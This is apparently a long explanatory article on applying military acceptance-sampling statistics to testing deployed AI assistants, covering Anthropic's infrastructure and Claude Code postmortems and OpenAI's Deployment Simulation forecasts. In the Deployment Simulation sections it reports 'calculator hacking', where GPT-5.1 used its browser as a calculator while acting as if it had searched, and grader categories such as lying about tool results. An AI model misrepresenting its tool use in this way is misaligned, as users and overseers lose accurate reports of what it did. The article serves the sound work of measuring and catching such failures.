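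The last edition was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which the department cancelled in 1995 in favour of a civilian standard. A separate military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, remains in effect, according to *Preservation of the military standards for acceptance sampling*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM.

The 1989 edition has rules for changing the amount of inspection as evidence accumulates. Inspectors start with a "normal" plan. If they reject two of any five consecutive lots, they move to a tightened plan, which is harder to pass. They return to the normal plan after accepting five lots in a row. If five lots fail under the tightened plan, acceptance stops until the manufacturer has corrected the problem. A manufacturer with ten accepted lots in a row, very few defects and steady production can qualify for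 reduced inspection.

Retesting an unchanged lot gives it more chances to pass by luck. A lot with a 5% failure rate has a 12% chance of passing the 100-item plan on one attempt and a 47% chance of passing at least once in five. The Army handbook therefore recommends stricter criteria for resubmitted lots and requires that defective items be removed or the lot reworked before resubmission. An AI company that reruns a failed test on an unchanged system likewise raises the chance that the system passes.

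*MIL-STD-1916* covers continuous production as well as separate lots. In continuous production, inspectors begin by checking every unit and may switch to sampling after enough consecutive units pass. They must return to checking every unit if a sampled unit fails, production stops for more than three operating days, or the units no longer share the same configuration. The last condition would often apply to AI systems.

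### Skipping some lots

A factory with an excellent record may be testing more than it needs to. Dodge proposed skip-lot sampling in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In a common version, inspectors test every lot until a set number in a row, such as six, have passed. They then test each new lot with a fixed probability, such as one in ten, and go back to testing every lot as soon as one fails.

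The fixed probability doesn't depend on how good or how old the record is. In *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, Boarnet and Powell (2025) replaced it with one that changes after every lot. They developed the method at the US Military Academy for small-calibre ammunition.

The method keeps a running count of rounds that passed and rounds that failed. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both old counts by 0.8, so older results lose influence. In one example, the counts stand at 81.8 passes and 9.8 failures after two tested lots. If inspectors skip the next lot, the counts shrink to 65.4 and 7.8. The estimated failure rate remains about 11%, but it rests on less evidence. Each skipped lot therefore makes the estimate less certain, which raises the chance of testing the next one. The customer sets the acceptable risk of receiving a bad lot, and inspectors skip lots as often as that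 risk allows.

Boarnet and Powell tried this method on simulated production, with 10% as the highest acceptable failure rate. At their strictest setting, it cut the number of tests by 51% when quality was steady and acceptable. When quality drifted over time, it cut the number by 23%, and the share of bad lots accepted rose only from 16.2% to 16.7%. In that case, the older method at its most cautious setting cut slightly more tests but accepted 17.4% of bad lots.

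When quality varied from lot to lot without a trend, testing every lot let through 30% of the bad ones, and the new method let through 71% even at its strictest setting. A good result for one lot was little help in predicting the next. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping tests where one more bad lot could seriously harm the soldiers who use the ammunition.

Skip-lot sampling might suit an AI assistant with a fixed configuration and a steady mix of requests. It would be poor at catching silent updates, because a long run of good results from the old configuration could lead the company to skip testing in the week the provider changed the model.

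### The same arithmetic for AI

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its assistant fails less than once in 10,000 uses. By the formula, it needs 29,956 samples with no failures. For 95% confidence and a low failure rate, the number of samples needed is about three divided by the rate.

A popular service may produce 30,000 answers in an hour, and testing them destroys nothing. The company doesn't need a larger sample for a billion uses than for a million, since the sample is a tiny part of either. But a human grader who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to grade them all.

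Even a sample with no failures can't rule out many failures in use. If a service handles a million uses a day, a failure rate just under one in 10,000 still means almost 100 failures daily. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean samples. The nuclear rule requires only a good chance of catching a defect that affects one weapon in ten. If the AI service passed the same 22 tests, it could still fail nearly 100,000 times a day.

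A suitable target therefore depends on how often people use the system, how serious a failure would be, and how many tests the company can afford. The furniture shop might handle 1,000 conversations a day. About 300 clean samples would rule out a failure rate of 1%, or ten failures a day, which may be good enough for questions about delivery dates but probably not for refunds. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the shop would have to grade every conversation for a month.

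A zero-failure plan of this size can also reject a good system. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 samples. If the company allows up to two failures, it needs about 63,000 samples for the same protection, but the good assistant then passes 97% of the time. The company has to choose the plan before it sees any results, because checking repeatedly and stopping when convenient changes the chances of passing a bad system and of rejecting a good one.

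The formula also requires separate random draws from a single lot. For an AI system, even a single sample has to be defined carefully, and the configuration must at least stay the same throughout the test. If the provider replaces the model after 20,000 clean answers, those answers are evidence about the old configuration, and the count for the new one restarts at zero.

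## What counts as a lot when every copy is identical

Two artillery shells from the same production lot are never exactly alike. One may have a slightly thinner seal and fail where another works, so testers sample the lot to measure how common the bad shells are. Copies of a model's weights are identical files of numbers, so examining ten thousand of them would reveal nothing more than examining one.

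An AI system's results vary instead because customers ask different things, software draws tokens at random, and the rest of the configuration can differ between servers. The failure rate is therefore a share of uses, not of copies. If the furniture shop's assistant fails 2% of the time, the shop can't fix the problem by finding and discarding faulty copies.

A flaw in the weights is present in every copy. Weapons can share flaws too, since a design error affects every unit of a type, but many of their faults are separate accidents of manufacture and storage. A backup part protects against separate accidents because it rarely fails at the same time as the original. Suppose the shop asks a second copy of the same model to check the first copy's refund decisions. If both copies misread the same claims, the second would miss almost all of the first's mistakes. Other shops that rent the model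 may have the same weakness. But a provider can replace the weights everywhere within days, whereas a weapons retrofit has to reach each weapon separately.

### One model name, several configurations

Even identical weights can give different results because companies run them in different ways. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The quantized model keeps its old name but calculates slightly differently, which can reduce its accuracy.

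The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can matter more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six engines running the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on school maths problems. On one type of processor, five engines scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and the sixth scored 73.3%. Switching among the first five would have made almost no difference to a user, but switching to the sixth would have lowered the score by about ten points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues that found a larger spread, 16.6 points across five engines, for a different model on the same problems. Of the machine-learning papers in that study that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named their engine.

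Providers of the same open model can also add different text around a user's prompt. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those of a reference copy. Two of the providers appeared to use an older system prompt and an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference in their answers. A test of one provider's Llama is therefore weak evidence about another's.

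### A working definition

For AI, a workable lot is one configuration over one period, and the unit is one conversation or task. The definition has to include the configuration because the model's name alone leaves out too much. It has to include the period because the mix of requests changes even when the configuration does not, as it did when the shop's supplier shipped tables with bad hinges.

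The shop could instead count each message as a unit, which would give it far more units, but messages in a conversation depend on one another. If the assistant misunderstands the order number in its first reply, its next five replies may all be wrong for the same reason, and the shop would count one mistake six times. Testers who attack a model face the same problem. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

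Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two periods when changes outside the weights made its service worse. These periods show how well this definition works.

### August and September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of the earlier period. The company ran Claude on three kinds of processor, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and wanted users to get the same quality from all of them.

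On 5 August, Anthropic's software began to send about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their work increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so a user who had one bad answer was likely to get more. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of all Sonnet 4 requests.

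Two more bugs appeared in late August. A wrong setting on the Google processors occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in English text. Another change exposed an old fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. To save time, the software roughly selected the most likely tokens before drawing one, and the fault sometimes dropped the most likely token of all. The fault depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

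Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", as the company explains in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A model can produce a wrong token in the middle of a programming task and still end up with working code, so a test that grades only the end result can miss the error.

Users noticed the bugs before the engineers did. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not reported. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits "detailed community reports" with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

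A random sample of all Sonnet 4 traffic might also have missed the misrouting. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, but 10% of misrouted ones do. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, a change too small for any practical sample to detect. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it rises only to 5.8%. If the company instead grades 500 answers from each group of servers, it should find about 25 failures in one group and 50 in the other, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The servers had different configurations, so they were different lots by the working definition, and pooling them would have hidden the fault.

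In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and began running evaluations continuously on its live production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live, and replaced its approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when ordinary software tests seemed to be missing. His objection is fair for the compiler fault, because a short program can check whether the most likely token is kept during selection, without grading any answers. But such a test catches only the faults that someone thought to test for, and this one appeared only under certain conditions, which a short test might not reproduce.

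### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The later period also involved three faults and a wave of complaints about Claude, so it is easy to confuse with the earlier one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies use to access the models directly, was unaffected.

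On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it told users about the change in a message in the product. InfoQ (2026) reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. That is too harsh in this case, since the tests did find a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

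The evaluations did miss the 26 March change. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

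Some people work mostly in these old sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". Willison (2026), a programmer, had 11 sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. A tester who starts a fresh session for every test would never trigger the bug, but sampling whole conversations at random from real use would include old sessions in proportion to how often people have them. This is another reason to make the conversation the unit.

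On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models they tested.

A drop in an assistant's success rate from 80% to 77% is easy to miss. A company needs to test each version of the prompt on about 2,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if it gives both versions the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

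Users again noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, it showed that Claude had shifted from doing research first towards editing code straight away. If the unit is a session, the sample size is 6,852, not 234,760. That is still large, but sessions collected by one person may not be typical of all users.

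The table shows how long each fault lasted in the two periods.

| Fault | Started | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Rare tokens made likely (Sonnet 4) | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Likeliest token dropped (Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
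| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The dates for the dropped tokens are approximate, since both are a day later in the incident log. Anthropic did not undo that change for an older model, Opus 3, until 12 September, and the routing fix did not reach every platform until about 18 September.

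After the 2026 problems, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to release changes that might reduce quality gradually, after a waiting period. These measures fit what went wrong, because staff had been using different versions and the earlier evaluations were too narrow. Gradual release also lets the company compare two configurations at the same time, under the same mix of requests.

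### Why repeats are not new samples

A company that restarts its count of test answers after every change will want to rebuild it quickly. The easiest way is to run the same prompts several times, but the extra answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose the furniture shop has 100 test prompts and runs each of them ten times. It now has 1,000 answers. If the assistant fails on the first run of a prompt, however, it is more likely than usual to fail on the second, because some prompts are harder than others. Statisticians describe this with the within-prompt correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a prompt's first result is no help in predicting its second, and 1 if each prompt always passes or always fails. For n answers with m runs of each prompt, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate is

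effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent samples. Running each prompt 100 times would give 10,000 answers worth about 198. At this correlation, no amount of repetition can make the shop's 100 prompts worth more than 200 samples, whereas 1,000 different prompts drawn independently and run once each would be worth the full 1,000.

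A correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, if the assistant fails about 53% of the time on one prompt in ten and never fails on the others. By running each prompt ten times, the shop would learn a lot about how often the assistant fails on the ten or so hard prompts in its set, but nothing more about how many of its customers' requests are hard, which also determines the overall failure rate.

Real correlations can be higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item in a test set ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models were rating items, not answering customers, so the shop would have to measure its own correlation. The result also matters for grading, because asking the same model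 to grade an answer ten times adds little to its first verdict.

Results from different prompts can be correlated too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses reading tests with several questions about one passage, and maths tests that contain the same question in many languages. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests, which testers often build by rewording a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, a test gives about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

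The usual remedy is to average the results for each prompt or group of related prompts and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, recommends this and notes that methods which correct for grouping become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups. Ten prompts would therefore be too few, even with a hundred runs each.

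A thousand independent answers with no failures would rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If correlation makes them worth only 182 independent answers, that limit rises to about 1.6%. Kaur warns that substituting the smaller number is only a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. That model still needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because every prompt gave the same result. The shop would have to take the value from earlier tests in which some answers failed.

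Kaur's example from practice is a safety test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. According to the company's report, 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. This gives a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number that were harmful. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to a user who receives only one.

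Repeating a test is still useful because it is the direct way to measure how consistently a system handles a given request. A single run could easily have missed the compiler fault of August 2025.

### Which changes should start a new lot

If every difference in configuration started a new lot, no lot would last long enough to test, because servers restart and the batches they process change from moment to moment. Testers need a way to tell an ordinary fluctuation from a real change.

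In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small model under nine configurations, each with one feature that makes serving faster or cheaper, and graded its answers to the same 3,380 requests under each. Sending the requests in a different order changed whether the answer was right for 1.72% of them. Seven of the features are supposed to leave the calculation unchanged, and they altered between 1.47% and 1.78% of the grades, about as many as reordering did. Another feature, which stores the model's working memory of the conversation in 8-bit numbers, altered 3.36%. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point in every configuration, so a company that compared only the averages would have seen little difference.

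This suggests that a change to the serving software should start a new lot if it alters clearly more grades than reordering does. The effect of reordering varies, and a comparison with one pair of runs wrongly rejected an unchanged configuration, so Rane advises at least three runs. The rule is somewhat strict for a company that cares only about the overall failure rate, because the 8-bit memory moved failures from some requests to others without changing the total much. But the shop cares more about refunds than about delivery dates, and its old results for refunds alone might no longer hold. Rane tested one small model on benchmark questions, and long, multi-step tasks may be more sensitive.

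A large change in software can pass such a comparison. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the main software through which customers reach Claude. Users of such software often rely on quirks that no test suite covers, so Anthropic checked the new version against the old one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. If a company shows this way that the two versions behave alike, it has good reason to apply its earlier results to the new version.

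The evidence supports roughly the following rules.

| Change | New lot? |
|---|---|
| New or quantized weights | Yes |
| System prompt, tools, default settings, or how much of the conversation the model receives | Yes, even for a single line |
| New engine, type of processor or serving software | Yes, unless a comparison finds no more altered grades than reordering causes |
| Restart, or a different batch of requests | No |
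| Traffic moved between servers with different configurations | No, but count each group of servers separately |
| A clear shift in what customers ask | Yes |

A company that rents its model will not see all of these changes. It can watch for them from outside, and it can also close each lot after a fixed period, such as a month, so that results from before an unnoticed change do not stay in the count for long.

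Under these rules, frequent small edits leave little time in which a test result applies. If the shop grades 50 conversations a day, it needs six days to collect the 300 clean samples that rule out a 1% failure rate. If it also edits its system prompt every Monday, it will finish each test just before the next edit invalidates the result. Making one larger edit a month would leave it about three weeks in which the result still applied.

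A clean record applies only to the configuration that was tested, but a failure may come from the weights, which the next configuration will probably share. After a change, the shop should therefore restart its count of clean conversations but keep its list of known failures, retesting each one until it has evidence that the fault is gone. Another shop that uses the same model could usefully test for those failures too, although the first shop's clean results would be very weak evidence about the second shop's assistant.

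## Sampling and grading a model's real use

In July 1954, a committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission visited the Sandia weapons laboratory. Walter MacNair told the visitors that the many customers who use an ordinary product give it an overall statistical test, which is impossible for nuclear weapons. Sandia had to invent substitutes, such as vibration tests, wind-tunnel tests and field trials of instrumented weapons. This work took about a third of the laboratory's budget, according to the minutes (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, *Forty-first Meeting of the General Advisory Committee*, 1954).

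Unlike Sandia, a company that deploys an AI assistant has customers using its product. It can estimate the assistant's failure rate from a random sample of production traffic (the requests real users send and the answers they get), as long as the sample covers the right uses and the grader is accurate.

### The mix of uses

How often software fails depends on what people do with it. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call the inputs that a program receives, together with their relative frequencies, its operational profile. They advise testers to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies, so that the failure rate in the test matches the rate in service. For a profile with K kinds of request, the overall failure rate is

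failure rate = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_K f_K

where w_k is the share of requests of kind k, and f_k is the failure rate on them. The furniture shop's 2.4% in spring and 8% in autumn came from this sum, with different shares and the same failure rates.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models by defining reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. If conversations are independent, the shop's assistant has a 30% chance of getting through 50 of them without a failure in spring, and 1.5% in autumn.

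In their experiments, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of questions like the first set and the rest like the second would see about 13% of answers fail, while a user with the opposite mix would see 41% fail. Neither user could learn much from a single published score.

A collection of difficult prompts can be an excellent way to find faults, but the share of them that a model fails is not its failure rate in service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an old study of nine large IBM programs. About a third of the programs' faults would each show up, on average, once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2.

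A fixed test set also becomes less representative as the operational profile changes. If the shop keeps separate results for each kind of request, it can partly correct for this by putting each kind's current share of requests into the formula. That would have been enough for the bad hinges, which changed only the shares. The shop would need a fresh sample if it received a kind of request that the test set lacks, or if the new damage claims were harder than the old ones.

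The shares are also estimates. If 20 of 200 logged conversations are damage claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Even if the shop knows the exact failure rate for each kind of conversation, that range puts its overall failure rate between 1.8% and 3.0%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to include this uncertainty in the final reliability figure, where it shrinks as the usage log grows.

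Weapons engineers work from a written document called the stockpile-to-target sequence. The Department of Energy's *Stockpile-to-Target Sequence (STS)* defines it as a document that sets out how the armed forces will move and use a weapon, and which physical and nuclear environments the weapon will encounter on the way to the target. Planners may turn out to be wrong about a war, but the document stays the same until they rewrite it. Nobody can hold an AI company's customers to such a document, so the company has to infer the conditions of use from logs.

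A company can still write down which uses its test result covers. Zhao gives a hypothetical rule for an assistant that handles billing disputes. The company accepts a version only if there is 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, for a stated group of customers and a limited period. Serious failures might include wrong billing advice or a false report that the dispute is settled. By the zero-failure formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would satisfy the rule if they were a random sample from those customers.

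### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A sample of current traffic measures the model already in service. Before a company replaces that model, it needs to know how often the new one will fail, although the new one has had no customers yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method for this at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

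1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's answer and everything after it, and let the candidate model answer instead.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
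5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The furniture shop could do the same with a message from a customer whose table arrived broken. It would remove the old assistant's reply and have the candidate write its own. The replay stops there because the customer's next message was a reaction to the old reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts.

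Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Another model graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from depictions of graphic violence to lies about what a tool had returned.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective, but the team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. A real decision about the release would have had to rely on the March set.

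### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual evaluations include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well Deployment Simulation and challenging prompts predicted whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

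These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. With smaller changes included, the counts were 20 and 16 out of 27. The gap among the larger changes is five cases, three of which concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had drawn no extremist content from either the old or the new model, so they gave no indication of the direction of change. The advantage is believable, since a small test set often can't measure something rare, but 13 cases are too few to show how large it is.

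The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation worked about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. Those cases matter most for a release, because assuming no change gives no warning of them.

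The best-known finding is "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The automated audit found this behaviour in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so it would have alerted OpenAI before the real one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

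Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers, and the true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining difference from its production traffic had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, apparently because the replay ran on different software from the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

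Weapons engineers have a similar problem, because a warhead fitted with telemetry does not fly quite like a real one. OpenAI can correct its version of the problem more easily, and Williams and colleagues report that they have since dealt with the software difference. They have not yet published forecasts that show how much this helped.

Changes in use still matter. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been a better guide. This is also a reason for each lot to cover a short period.

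OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing a single case or more. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of graded answers needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

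Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. The team concluded that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers. At that rate, about 20 cases should appear among 700,000 conversations. The team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, but calculator hacking is the only real example that supports this assumption.

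### Agents that use tools

An agent is harder to replay because it acts on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. If an unreleased model made these calls on live systems during a test, it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI staff had run with its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The model imitating the tools could look up the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to some live services.

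A judge model then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had them all. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones. The sample included only sessions whose complete code had survived, so the method may work less well where records are incomplete.

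The furniture shop could do the same for refunds, using an imitation payment tool to replay thousands of damage claims without paying anyone. The imitation would have to reproduce the real tool's delays and errors. OpenAI found it useful to replay service failures from the original session, because unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave.

### Privacy, and a version for outsiders

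OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and software first removed names and other identifying details. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, customers who rent the models through the API, and conversations with attached files. People may well ask their most sensitive questions in temporary chats, so these exclusions could bias the rates. The furniture shop rents its model, so such a sample would leave out its traffic. The shop should treat OpenAI's rates as weak evidence about its assistant and sample its own conversations.

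The shop would face the same conflict on a smaller scale. If it deletes order numbers before grading, the graders can't check whether a refund was due. It could instead keep the numbers and let only a few trained employees see them.

Researchers outside the large AI companies usually have no access to production traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll, both OpenAI researchers, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with production rates.

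The estimates were more accurate than the age of the data suggests. In Williams and colleagues' version of the analysis, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, but in Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

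WildChat was much less accurate for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tool results. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, which helps explain why they reveal little about agents. An outside group could use WildChat to tell common failures in ordinary chat from rare ones, but it isn't reliable enough to detect a small change between two versions of a model.

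Outsiders also can't check their own forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they had OpenAI's private data. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may be less accurate for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies check public datasets like WildChat against their own traffic, which would help outsiders without revealing anyone's conversations.

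### Sampling more where failures are likely

With a uniform random sample, graders spend most of their time on easy requests. If the furniture shop grades 500 conversations in spring, only about 50 will be damage claims, so it will know its failure rate on those claims only to within about 10 percentage points.

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's share of the traffic. The Army similarly divides its ammunition by storage climate. If the shop grades 250 delivery questions and 250 damage claims, then at the failure rates of 1% and 15% it should find 2 or 3 failures in the first group and 37 or 38 in the second. Weighting the results by the spring shares gives an estimate of 2.4%, as before. The margin of error falls from 10 points to 4.4 for damage claims, and from 1.3 points to 1.2 for the overall rate.

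The weights are essential. Someone who simply divided the 40 failures by the 500 graded conversations would report a failure rate of 8%.

For rarer failures, a company can have a program that is cheap to run score every conversation for risk, and then grade a larger share of the risky ones. If it grades one in ten conversations of a certain kind, each graded conversation counts as ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies such weights to content that breaks a platform's rules, and warns that very uneven weights make the estimate less precise. For example, one failure among conversations sampled at 1 in 1,000 would add 1,000 failures to the estimated total. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways to choose and weight tests for models that write code.

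The company can make such a correction only if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. Weapons engineers can't make one for the pits they pick by judgement. Williams and colleagues did not use stratified sampling, but they suggest that later versions of Deployment Simulation could use it to find rarer failures.

### False alarms outnumber rare failures

Deployment Simulation uses the same graders before and after a release, so their mistakes affect both the forecast and the measurement. An accurate forecast shows that the method can predict how often the grader will flag answers, but not that the flagged answers are bad. With GPT-5.4, for instance, the grader flagged 3.7 in 100,000 answers as unsafe help with self-harm. A grader that wrongly flagged 5 in 100,000 good answers would report a higher rate than that even if the model never failed. OpenAI had validated its graders, but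 Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1% of its answers. Its grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers. For 100,000 answers, the expected results are as follows.

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |

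The grader flags 0.59% of answers as failures, almost six times the true failure rate, and only about 15% of those flags are correct. The overestimate comes from good answers flagged by mistake, not from the grader's 90% catch rate. Good answers outnumber failures 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the failures do.

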